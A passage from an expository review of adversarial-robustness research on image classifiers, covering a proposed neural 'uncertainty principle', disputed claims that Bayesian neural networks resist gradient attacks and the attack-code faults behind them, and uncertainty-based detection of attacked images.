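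They also tested label smoothing, which trains a network towards less confident targets, the opposite aim of Cubuk and colleagues' penalty. On MNIST, label smoothing alone slightly reduced robustness, because the gap collapsed along with the gradients, but it greatly improved robustness when combined with random noise on the training images. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) also credits label smoothing with reducing the gradient difference, and claims a benefit at least against gradient-based attacks. If raising and lowering confidence can both help, small gaps are probably not the main cause of vulnerability. They indicate which images will flip first, but the gradients determine how large a perturbation is needed to flip them.

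The abstract that the ICLR conference lists for *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint attributes adversarial vulnerability to the network's uncertainty, while the ICLR abstract states that the distributions of score differences have a universal form. The experiments support the ICLR claim much better.

### An uncertainty relation for the loss

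In quantum physics, the position and momentum of a particle cannot both have an arbitrarily small spread. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks*, propose that the same mathematics prevents a network from being both extremely accurate and extremely robust. In place of the particle's wave function they use the network's loss for a label $Y$, rescaled so that its square integrates to 1 over all images:

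$$\psi_Y(X) = \frac{l(f(X,\theta),Y)}{\sqrt{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = \int l(f(X,\theta),Y)^2\,dX.$$

The paired quantities are the value of pixel $i$ and the derivative with respect to that pixel, which Zhang and colleagues call the attack operator because FGSM follows the same gradient. Their relation is

$$\sigma_{x_i}\,\sigma_{p_i} \ge \tfrac12.$$

Here $\sigma_{x_i}$ is the spread of the pixel's value when each image is weighted by the square of its loss, and $\sigma_{p_i}$ is meant to be the corresponding spread of the derivative. A Gaussian $\psi$ reaches the bound. If its $\sigma_{x_i}$ is 0.5, its $\sigma_{p_i}$ is 1. Narrowing the curve to a fifth of its width raises $\sigma_{p_i}$ to 5, because a narrower function has to be steeper. The Fourier limit on small convolution kernels comes from the same theorem, applied to a filter instead of a loss.

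The theorem assumes that the squared loss has a finite integral, but because pixel values have a limited range, it also needs $\psi$ to fall to zero at the ends of that range. A network with the same loss for every image violates the inequality. With pixels between 0 and 1, $\sigma_{x_i}$ is about 0.29 and the derivative is zero everywhere, so the product is zero. In defining the attack operator, Zhang and colleagues also mistakenly leave out the factor $-i$ that physicists include, and without it the squared spread of the derivative comes out negative. Restoring the factor fixes this, and $\sigma_{p_i}^2$ becomes the integral of the squared derivative of $\psi$.

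Even a corrected inequality would have little bearing on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues draw the functions for "car" and "deer" as separate bumps, so that narrower bumps overlap less and the classifier makes fewer mistakes. But the loss for the label "car" is low on cars and high on nearly everything else. A narrow $\psi_{\text{car}}$ would mean that the images with a high "car" loss are similar to each other, which doesn't make a classifier good at recognizing cars. The link to robustness is also weak, because $\sigma_{p_i}$ averages over all possible pixel arrays, most of which look like noise, while an attacker needs only one direction in which a small change to a real photograph fools the classifier.

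### Testing the trade-off

Zhang and colleagues trained standard classifiers and measured their accuracy after different numbers of passes through the training data. They used a four-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. YGCNN is a small convolutional network from a public tutorial.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, 1 pass | Clean accuracy, 50 passes | Robust accuracy, 1 pass | Robust accuracy, 50 passes |
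|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet | 97.3% | 98.7% | 41.4% | 53.7% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 98.7% | 99.6% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, YGCNN | 97.4% | 99.2% | 59.8% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 45.7% | 63.1% | 12.5% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.4% | 86.9% | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogleNet | 67.7% | 86.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |

Four of the six networks lost robustness as they became more accurate, and two improved on both measures. Zhang and colleagues explain the two exceptions by saying they had not reached the lower bound. This is logically possible, since an inequality forces a trade-off only near the bound. But they infer the distance to the bound from whether a trade-off appears, rather than measuring it, so the relation is compatible with any result.

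Cubuk and colleagues found the opposite tendency in an automated search for robust architectures. Among 9,360 networks trained briefly and adversarially on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy correlated strongly with clean accuracy. The best architecture from a second search had 93.2 per cent clean accuracy and 50.1 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 87.3 and 50.0 per cent for Mądry and colleagues' network. A general limit may still exist, but the Mądry network was evidently not close to it.

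Zhang and Meng, who co-wrote the earlier paper, later tried to measure the spreads in *Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Neural Network Vulnerabilities* (2024). They tracked both spreads over 50 epochs of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and report that one tends to fall as the other rises. The exact integrals have 784 dimensions for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so they approximated them by setting the pixels to average values, varying one at a time and combining the results. They consider the estimates good enough for trends but not for absolute values, so the estimates cannot show how close a network is to the bound.

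Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, restore the relation's missing factor, explicitly state the assumption that boundary terms vanish, and add a term for the correlation between inputs and gradients. They estimate this correlation from the angle between a single image and its loss gradient, and report that training that suppresses the strongest input–gradient products improves robustness without adversarial training. However, the angle gives the correlation across random directions for one image, whereas the theorem concerns the correlation across many images along one direction. The training method could therefore work for reasons unrelated to the uncertainty relation.

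### The frequency reading of the same results

Zhang and colleagues also reversed the sign of the FGSM step, so that it moved an image towards its correct class instead of away from it. They repeated this step 200 times on training images, which made the images easier to classify and harder to attack. They then trained a Pix2Pix network, which turns one image into another, to predict the accumulated correction from the original image alone. If the network worked on test images, adding its output to them would raise both clean and robust accuracy.

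On CIFAR-10, both accuracies of the combined system fell as the classifier trained for longer. Results on MNIST were mixed. With the ConvNet trained for 50 passes, the corrections raised robust accuracy from 53.7 to 98.0 per cent, but with the ResNet they lowered it from 98.3 to 51.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take the failures as evidence that a network cannot resolve both an image and its paired gradient. A simpler explanation, which needs no uncertainty relation, is that the corrections point towards the correct label, so predicting them perfectly would require the correct label of every test image.

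Their supplement offers another reading, based on the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency functions first, which Xu and colleagues call the frequency principle and Rahaman and colleagues call spectral bias. Suppose each training step removes 10 per cent of the remaining error in a slowly varying part of the target function but only 1 per cent in a rapidly varying part. After 20 steps, 12 per cent of the error remains in the slowly varying part and 82 per cent in the rapidly varying part. Zhang and colleagues argue that a classifier trained for longer has learned more high-frequency features, so its correction patterns contain more high frequencies and are harder for a second network to reproduce. They measured the pattern from a single reversed step and found that its high-frequency content rose roughly in line with test accuracy.

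This argument switches between the two meanings of frequency, because the learning tendency concerns response frequency and the measurement concerns spatial frequency. The measurement is also coarse, since only a 4 × 4 square of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients counts as low-frequency on CIFAR-10. Taking the sign of the gradient itself adds high frequencies.

| Result | Uncertainty relation | Frequency reading |
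|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers lose robustness during training | They are near the bound | They have learned more high-frequency features |
| Two MNIST classifiers gain both accuracies | They are above the bound | No clear prediction |
| Correction patterns gain high frequencies | No prediction | Predicted |
| Pix2Pix helps less with longer-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers | Images and gradients cannot both be resolved | The patterns contain more fine detail |
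| Pix2Pix helps the MNIST ConvNet reach higher robust accuracy after longer training | The classifier is above the bound | Unexpected, if its patterns also gained high frequencies |

The data do not distinguish between the two readings. The frequency reading is easier to refute because it predicts a measurable change in the patterns, but longer training changes many things besides frequency. The readings also overlap mathematically. With the factor $-i$ restored, $\sigma_{p_i}$ is the spread of the response frequencies in $\psi$. The uncertainty relation sets a minimum for that spread, while the frequency principle describes the order in which training adds faster variation, so they can both be true of the same network. A better test would train Pix2Pix on only the low-frequency part of the correction patterns. If fine detail is the obstacle, Pix2Pix should reproduce that part about equally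 well for briefly and fully trained classifiers.

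## Do Bayesian neural networks keep their accuracy under attack?

Unlike the accounts in the previous section, Bayesian averaging needs many networks, and it should help if these networks err in different directions. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) formalised this idea as a theorem in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, and reported that a BNN sampled with HMC still classified 97.0 per cent of MNIST digits correctly under PGD. Feng and colleagues re-tested this result with corrected attack code and measured 2.19 per cent accuracy. Feng and colleagues accept the theorem, so the dispute is about the experiments and how much the theorem implies for real networks.

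### Why the gradients might cancel

The theorem treats natural images as lying on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the pixel space around it. Suppose a network has zero loss everywhere on this surface. Moving along the surface leaves the loss unchanged, so any loss gradient must point at right angles to it, towards inputs unlike any in the data. The data do not constrain the network there, so another network can fit them equally well and have the opposite gradient. If the posterior gives both networks the same weight, their gradients cancel in the average, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no gradient to use for changing the input.

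A hypothetical classifier with two inputs and the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ shows how this works. If $x_2$ is zero in every training example, the data can determine $w_1$ but not $w_2$, so networks with $w_2 = 3$ and $w_2 = -3$ fit equally well. Raising $x_2$ by 0.5 raises the score by 1.5 in the network with $w_2 = 3$ and lowers it by 1.5 in the other. The average of the two scores stays the same, although either network alone would be easy to fool.

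Carbone and colleagues proved that the opposite network exists, assuming unlimited data and a network wide enough to represent any smooth function. They then relied on an uninformative prior to make the two networks equally probable, because otherwise they would not cancel. If the posterior made $w_2 = 3$ twice as probable as $w_2 = -3$, the average of $w_2$ would be 1 instead of 0.

In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) call the cancellation in the earlier paper a conjecture and prove it under more specific assumptions. The BNN must be infinitely wide, its weights must have independent Gaussian priors centred on zero, and the data surface must be a linear subspace, meaning it is flat and passes through the origin.

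The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide BNN is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel $K(x,x')$ describes how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. After training, the average output is a weighted sum over the training inputs $x_i$:

$$\bar f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i).$$

In the simplest case, the kernel depends only on the dot product, so $K(x,x_i) = g(x\cdot x_i)$. Let $v$ be a direction at right angles to the surface. The slope of the average output in that direction is

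$$\sum_i a_i\, g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i),$$

and every term is zero because $v$ is at right angles to every training input. The kernels of wide networks also depend on the length of $x$, but for a point on the surface this contributes nothing to the slope along $v$ either. Bortolussi and colleagues extend the result to classification with two classes.

This part of the proof holds for a training set of any size. Unlimited data matter for the component of the loss gradient along the surface, which vanishes only if the loss there is zero.

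The final theorem is about the network's output, which avoids a problem with arguing from the loss. A differentiable loss that is never negative has zero gradient wherever it equals zero, because that is its minimum. This holds even for a single network, whereas flattening the output requires averaging. With squared error, for example, the loss gradient is $2(f-y)\nabla f$, which is zero when $f=y$ however steep the network is.

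Bortolussi and colleagues tested the cancellation on a small regression problem with two inputs and all the data on a line. With 512 hidden units, the output's average slope at right angles to the line was 0.123 for an ordinary network and between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC networks, depending on the assumed noise in the data. In both kinds of network, this slope was smaller with 512 units than with 16, while the slope along the line stayed between 1.2 and 1.6. The cancellation therefore seems to be real, at least when inputs can leave the data in only one direction.

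### The original attacks

Carbone and colleagues trained fully connected HMC networks and variational networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They attacked 500 images from each dataset with a budget of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the loss gradient over 250 posterior samples. For comparison, they changed each pixel by +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The table gives the accuracies they reported.

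| Dataset and method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes reduce accuracy more than either attack does. Carbone and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the vanishing gradient. But if random signs reduce the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 85.0 per cent, its true robust accuracy cannot be higher than that. PGD evidently missed many damaging perturbations that random signs produced, so the 97.0 per cent accuracy under PGD reflects the attack's weakness more than the network's robustness.

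They also compared more than 1,000 network configurations. Among ordinary networks with high accuracy, the more accurate ones were less robust to FGSM, whereas the more accurate HMC networks were more robust. The budgets differed between training methods, so the plots can't be used to compare the methods' robustness directly. The trend within the HMC networks also depends on FGSM working properly.

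Bortolussi and colleagues later reported new results for networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. The attack budget was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST. They added the Carlini–Wagner attack and measured robustness as the share of test images on which the attack failed.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
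| MNIST, variational | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| FashionMNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

These numbers look more plausible, since PGD now does more damage than FGSM in every row. The HMC networks are still by far the most robust, but they are also the least accurate on clean images. A network that fits the data less closely may have an output that varies more slowly as the input changes, which would make it harder to attack even without any cancellation. The low clean accuracy also fits poorly with the theorem, which predicts the most protection when the loss is close to zero.

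### Attacks that do not rely on the BNN's gradient

If averaging only makes the gradient useless, an attacker can still search for perturbations without it. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020) tried three ways of doing this in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Wicker and Laurenti had also worked on the original theorem.

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) changes the input slightly, observes how the BNN's averaged prediction changes, and estimates the gradient from the difference. The second method trains an ordinary network to imitate the BNN, uses gradients to attack the imitation, and then tries the resulting inputs on the BNN. The third, a genetic algorithm, starts with random perturbations within the budget, compares them in pairs and keeps whichever in each pair raises the loss more. It then combines the ones it kept, randomly alters some of the results and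 repeats.

Against HMC networks trained on MNIST, ZOO did about as well as PGD, the imitation did considerably better, and the genetic algorithm did best. Across the methods they tested, Yuan and colleagues report adversarial examples for up to 40 per cent of the images that gradient attacks had failed to flip. The genetic algorithm was also the best attack on HMC networks trained on FashionMNIST, but PGD was best against the approximations that need less computation. Yuan and colleagues note that the HMC networks were still considerably more robust than ordinary networks usually are.

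An attacker who knows the BNN's weights should do at least as well as one who works from an imitation of the network. When the imitation gives better results, the direct attack is probably following a misleading gradient. Yuan and colleagues expected this because of the vanishing-gradient theorem, but a miscalculated gradient would have the same effect. Their PGD attack also took only five steps.

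Bortolussi and colleagues tested BNNs with ZOO, a gradient-free attack, and found it much less effective than against ordinary networks. They chose ZOO because it had worked on networks that hide their gradients. Yuan and colleagues had already found that ZOO was no better than PGD against HMC networks, while the genetic algorithm was more effective than PGD. Although ZOO doesn't use the network's gradient, it estimates one from small changes to single pixels. If these changes hardly affect the averaged prediction, the estimate gives ZOO as little guidance as the gradient gives PGD. The result from Bortolussi and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that HMC networks withstand gradient-free attacks in general.

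### The faults in the attack code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind several claims that BNNs are robust. They found three faults in the code for the gradient-cancellation experiments, and each fault weakens the attack.

The code applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's class scores into probabilities. Standard attack software takes scores as input and applies softmax itself, but a BNN has already applied it to average the probabilities of its sampled networks. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 for the right class into 0.23, and gives each of the other classes about 0.085. The loss that the attack is meant to raise can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, instead of from zero to infinity.

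The attack also averaged the loss gradients of the sampled networks, when it should have followed the gradient of the loss for the averaged prediction. The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, and brightening a pixel would lower the first probability by 0.02 and raise the second by 0.001. The averaged probability would fall from 0.455 to 0.4455, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. But the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, which changes steeply near zero. The first network's loss would rise by about 0.02 and the second's would fall by about 0.10, lowering the average loss. An attack on the average loss would therefore darken the pixel, because the network that is already wrong dominates the averaged gradient.

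The remaining fault was numerical. The sampled networks had very large class scores. If the right class leads by 300, the probability of any other class is about $10^{-130}$, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic normally used for neural networks. The calculated gradient is then exactly zero, so FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the perturbation, which reduces a lead of 300 to 3. They then tested the perturbed image on the original network.

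This fault could explain why random noise did more damage than PGD, since noise changes every pixel regardless of the gradient. It may also have contributed to the correlation between accuracy and robustness, if more accurate HMC networks had larger scores and therefore more zero gradients.

With the faults corrected, the accuracies on MNIST were very different.

| Method | Clean accuracy | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
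|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The attack budgets may also have differed. Carbone and colleagues' paper gives 0.1, while Feng and colleagues used 0.3 and 40 PGD steps instead of 15. The attack function that Feng and colleagues reprint from the public code defaults to 0.3, so it is unclear which budget produced the original numbers. If it was 0.1, some of the drop comes from tripling the budget. The re-test still shows that the code had serious faults, but it does not give the HMC network's accuracy at 0.1.

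Feng and colleagues also re-tested a BNN with a robustness penalty that Jiaru Zhang, Yang Hua and colleagues proposed in 2021. The original attack on that BNN followed the gradient of only one randomly chosen network, and used a PGD step size many thousands of times larger than the budget. Correcting the attack reduced the BNN's accuracy under PGD on MNIST from 11.4 to 4.2 per cent at a budget of 0.16, and from 3.6 to 0.04 per cent at 0.3.

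One of their recommendations, to increase the budget until the network fails, would have exposed most of these faults. Any classifier should fail once the attacker can change the image enough, so if the network doesn't, the attack is probably flawed.

### New networks and CIFAR-10

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks and attacked the averaged prediction with 40-step PGD. Each step used 10 posterior samples, and the final prediction averaged 100. They compared HMC with MC dropout and two kinds of variational inference, one that approximates the posterior over weights and one that works with the functions the weights produce. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST (budget 0.3) and FashionMNIST (0.1), and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 (8/255). The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD.

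| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% → 0.57% | 92.33% → 6.73% | not tested |
| MC dropout | 99.39% → 0.52% | 93.04% → 5.37% | 94.12% → 4.23% |
| Variational, weights | 99.21% → 0.64% | 92.58% → 5.50% | 94.75% → 5.25% |
| Variational, functions | 99.27% → 0.60% | 92.58% → 5.45% | 93.48% → 5.18% |
| Ordinary | 99.34% → 1.10% | 92.27% → 8.02% | 93.46% → 4.74% |

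Every network does worse than random guessing, and on MNIST and FashionMNIST the ordinary network does slightly better than the BNNs. These differences are too small to suggest that Bayesian training is harmful, but the results show that it gives no protection at these budgets. By comparison, Kanai and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network kept 84.9 per cent accuracy under PGD at the same budget of 0.3.

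On CIFAR-10, the function-based BNN kept 43.9 per cent accuracy under the weaker FGSM attack, compared with 24.0 per cent for the ordinary network. This advantage almost disappeared when the attacker took 40 steps. On MNIST, the HMC network did worse than the ordinary one even under FGSM (21.4 compared with 37.2 per cent).

When every network's accuracy under attack is close to zero, a moderate benefit from averaging could go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues therefore tried smaller attack budgets and varied the prior and the training settings. Robust accuracy depended a lot on these choices, but they found no marked advantage for BNNs. They also cite a 2021 thesis in which Arno Blaas found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

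The quality of the HMC sampling is a weakness on both sides. Feng and colleagues discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 simulation steps per sample. Bortolussi and colleagues used 10 or 20 steps per sample for the networks described above. Izmailov and colleagues sometimes needed tens of thousands of passes through the data for one sample. Their networks were larger, but the difference is big enough to doubt that either side sampled the true posterior well. (Feng and colleagues' appendix also gives a clean accuracy of about 96 per cent for their HMC setup on MNIST, which does not match the 99.26 per cent in the main results.)

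No one in this dispute tested HMC on CIFAR-10. Yuan and colleagues could not reach good accuracy with it on that dataset, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger HMC networks are robust. The negative result on CIFAR-10 therefore applies only to approximations that need less compute than HMC.

### Why the theorem gave so little protection

Feng and colleagues explicitly accept the theoretical analysis but say it does not seem to support the earlier experimental results. Real networks violate its assumptions in several ways, and even under those assumptions the theorem guarantees something weaker than robust accuracy.

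The theorem applies to an average over the whole posterior, while a practical BNN averages a limited number of samples. The gradient left over from this finite average is small, but FGSM and PGD use only its sign, as Carbone and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a linear score has 700 inputs that are zero in all the training data, and the weights on them vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a budget of 0.1, FGSM shifts the score of one sampled network by about 5.6. If the classifier averages 100 such networks and the attacker knows which ones, the shift is still about 0.56. The shift shrinks with the square root of the number of networks averaged, so a large reduction takes many samples.

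Sampling error alone probably does not explain the BNNs' complete failure, though. With MC dropout, for example, Feng and colleagues' attack drew 10 random networks at each step, and the perturbation also fooled the averaged prediction of 100 networks. If the networks had mostly opposite gradients, a perturbation found with one set should not have worked so well on another. The sampled networks apparently share much of their vulnerability.

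One possible reason is that the data do not lie on a flat surface. Moving a digit sideways or changing its slant traces a curved path through pixel space, so a direction at right angles to the surface at one image may not be at right angles to it at another. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation if the surface is nearly flat around each image, because distant training images often have little influence. But a flat surface would leave out some of the fine detail in natural images, and if all the networks use that detail in the same way, their weights on it won't cancel.

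Approximating the posterior adds another problem. Variational inference often underestimates how much the weights can vary, which makes the sampled networks too similar. Yuan and colleagues found a clear example with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training. Under PGD on MNIST, accuracy was about 95 per cent for HMC and about 10 per cent for SWAG. The doubts about PGD above apply to the HMC figure, but the SWAG figure is enough to show that a distribution over weights does not always protect a network.

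Even in the infinite limit, the zero slope applies only to points exactly on the data surface. The kernel of a wide network depends on the squared length of the input. Moving a distance $t$ away from the surface adds $t^2$ to it, and the slope of $t^2$ is zero only at $t=0$. The average output can therefore change as the input moves away from the surface. PGD can find a slope to follow when it starts from a random point within the budget, because this moves it off the surface. Bortolussi and colleagues' plots show that the slope of the Gaussian process is zero on the data line but not away from it. The theorem covers only the data surface, where an attack without a random start begins, so it does not prove robust accuracy, which would have to hold at every point within the budget.

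### What the re-test left open

Feng and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, because these were enough to break every network they tested. They did not repeat the genetic-algorithm or ZOO experiments. This matters little for the networks that PGD broke, since an image with a known adversarial example is not robust, whatever other attacks find. But their re-test takes its reported numbers from Carbone and colleagues' table, so it does not check the later result of 86.4 per cent for HMC under PGD. The attack in that later paper still averages loss gradients, so 86.4 per cent may well be too high.

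Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025) kept the preprint's title for the journal version and still claim robustness to both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. The journal accepted it on 30 March 2024 and published it online that April, so the researchers may have had little time to respond to a paper from the same year. The preprint does not cite Feng and colleagues. Carbone and colleagues' code page for the 2020 paper directs readers to updated code and experiments but does not discuss the faults.

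### Training a BNN on attacks

A BNN can also learn from adversarial examples directly. Ordinary variational inference looks for a distribution over weights, $q(w)$, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(y\mid x,w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term rewards weights that predict the training labels well. The second penalises $q$ for differing from the prior $p$. Bayesian adversarial training replaces $x$ in the first term with an attacked image $x+\delta$, so the term rewards only weights that classify the attacked image well.

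Xuanqing Liu and colleagues combined BNNs with adversarial training and some extra regularisation in *Adv-BNN* (2018), and argued that random weights would make adversarial training work better. According to Feng and colleagues' review, Roland Zimmermann found in 2019 that the robustness decreased significantly when the attack used gradients averaged over the random weights. Feng and colleagues add that the remaining robustness might come entirely from the adversarial training. Separating the effect of the random weights from that of adversarial training would require training an ordinary network on equally strong attacks and comparing it with the BNN under an attack on the averaged prediction. Adaku Uchendu and colleagues (2021) also combined BNNs with adversarial training, and observed only small improvements.

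Matthew Wicker and colleagues (2021) changed the variational objective to obtain robustness they could certify mathematically. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the code for that paper too. The reported accuracy of an HMC network on FashionMNIST was 40 per cent at a budget of 0.1, but Feng and colleagues would expect about 6 per cent after correcting the attack. This criticism concerns the measured accuracy under attack. A mathematical certificate would not depend on the attack code.

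Feng and colleagues also object that these methods are no longer proper Bayesian inference. Once the attacked images replace the originals, $q$ does not approximate the posterior of the original model. This is a serious problem for interpreting the BNN's uncertainty in the usual way. It matters less if the goal is only a robust classifier, in which case the useful comparison is with ordinary adversarial training.

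Adversarial training can also reduce the variety among sampled networks that makes averaging them useful. Bao Gia Doan and colleagues (2022) observed that applying it directly to a BNN may collapse the posterior around a single mode, making the sampled networks nearly identical. Their average may then differ little from one adversarially trained network. To counter the collapse, Doan and colleagues added an objective based on information gain.

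## Can uncertainty reveal an attacked input?

A BNN that misclassifies attacked images could still be useful if its uncertainty were high on them, because a system could then reject them. This requires less than robust accuracy, since the network doesn't have to recover the correct label. According to Smith and Gal's geometric argument, described earlier, attacks push images away from the training data and into regions where plausible networks disagree, so uncertainty should be high.

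### When an idealised model has no adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, turn this argument into a theorem. They define an adversarial example as an input that is far from the training data but gets a confident prediction, or one where a small change turns one confident prediction into a different confident one. An unconfident mistake does not count, so the theorem is about detection, not accuracy.

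With two classes and a confidence threshold of 90 per cent, the theorem needs two conditions:

- The model is invariant to every transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged, and every network in the posterior classifies the training images and their transformed copies correctly with probability 1. Because the output is continuous, each of these images then has a small ball around it in which the averaged prediction stays confident and correct.
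- Everywhere outside these balls, the mutual information is higher than the entropy of a 90/10 prediction, which is 0.47 bits.

No input gets a prediction that is both confident and wrong. An input inside a ball gets a confident prediction with the right label. For an input outside all the balls, the mutual information exceeds 0.47 bits. The total entropy is at least as large, so neither class can reach a probability of 90 per cent.

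The invariance condition is there to guarantee coverage, meaning that the model accepts new images it ought to recognise. Without it, a model could satisfy the second condition by rejecting everything except near-copies of its training images. Gal and Smith illustrate this with a dataset of two concentric spheres, where each point's label is the sphere it lies on. A model with built-in rotation invariance needs only one training point per sphere to classify all the others. A BNN without this invariance would have no adversarial examples on the spheres, but it would reject almost every valid point.

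Nobody can list all the relevant transformations for photographs. Gal and Smith argue that low test error is a sign that existing networks have learned suitable invariances. This seems optimistic, because a new photograph usually differs from every training photograph by much more than an attack would change it. To reveal an attack, the model's uncertainty has to rise with the attack's small change but not with these larger natural differences.

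Distance from the training data cannot by itself reveal an attacked input. In a Gaussian process with the common squared-exponential kernel and a single noise-free training point, the variance at distance $d$ from that point is a fraction $1-\exp(-d^2/\ell^2)$ of its maximum, where $\ell$ is the kernel's length scale. An attack that moves the training image by a tenth of $\ell$ raises the variance to 1 per cent of the maximum, while a legitimate new image at a distance of $\ell$ has 63 per cent. Any variance threshold that accepts the new image therefore also accepts the attacked one.

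Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved such a model exists. The second condition also nearly assumes the conclusion, so the main question is whether real networks approximately satisfy it.

They tested this on synthetic digits whose probability density they could calculate. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, to represent each MNIST digit with two numbers, then used it to generate 5,000 images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. The results supported the argument. One-step attacks on an ordinary network moved the images to regions of lower density, and the mutual information of an HMC network was higher where density was lower.

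They then attacked both networks with the momentum iterative method, a multi-step gradient attack that carries part of each step's direction into the next. The table shows how often the label changed.

| Network | Attack, budget 0.1 | Random noise, 0.1 | Attack, budget 0.2 | Random noise, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 14% | 10% | 32% | 23% |
| Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 97% | 3% |

The HMC network's entropy also rose as the attack budget increased, whereas the ordinary network became very confident in its wrong answers. But the attack drew a new network from the posterior for every gradient calculation, which made its gradients noisy. An attack on the average of many networks might have done better. The HMC network was also more sensitive to random noise than the ordinary one. The images lie on a two-dimensional surface, which makes the setting unusually favourable.

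MC dropout did worse. Its uncertainty had "holes", regions far from the data where its mutual information was close to zero but HMC's was not. Gal and Smith searched these holes for meaningless images that the dropout network classified with more than 90 per cent confidence, and succeeded in 76 per cent of cases, though the sample was only 15 images. Combining several separately trained dropout networks filled some of the holes. Gal and Smith conclude that the main obstacle is poor approximation of the posterior.

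### Early detectors

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues described the first detector of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), before the theorem appeared. They ran each image through a dropout network several times and measured how much the outputs varied. Smith and Gal later showed that this variance is proportional to the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, which may explain why such an ad hoc measure worked.

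Feinman and colleagues combined the dropout variance with a density estimate computed from the network's last hidden layer. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the density estimate is meant to detect inputs far from a class, while the variance covers low-confidence regions where the density estimate is ineffective.

A detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher score than a randomly chosen unattacked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In tests across several image datasets and attacks, the combined detector reached an AUC of 0.9 or more in some cases, even when the unattacked images included noisy ones.

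These attacks tried only to change the label. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to keep the uncertainty low, since it is another differentiable output of the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods and broke all of them by choosing a loss for each. Smith and Gal, however, call the dropout method among them a partial exception. Both descriptions can be true if dropout made the attack harder without preventing it, which is how Smith and Gal describe their own dropout networks.

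Ambrish Rawat, Martin Wistuba and Maria-Irina Nicolae (2017) compared four Bayesian methods and also reported good detection. Feng and colleagues point out that the study used only FGSM on MNIST. That is a weak attack on an easy dataset, so the results are little evidence of how well the methods detect attacks that take more steps.

Smith and Gal then tested photographs of cats and dogs. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, added dropout before a new final layer, and averaged 20 passes. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The table gives their results at a budget of 10/255. The basic iterative method is closely related to PGD.

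| Attack | Labels changed | AUC, total entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 55% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Basic iterative method | 92% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Momentum iterative method | 91% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Mutual information looks moderately useful against the two stronger attacks. The AUC of 0.05 for entropy means that in 95 per cent of pairs of one attacked and one unattacked image, the network was more certain about the attacked one. A system could in principle reject images when the network is too certain about them, but an attacker could avoid this by stopping the attack a few steps earlier.

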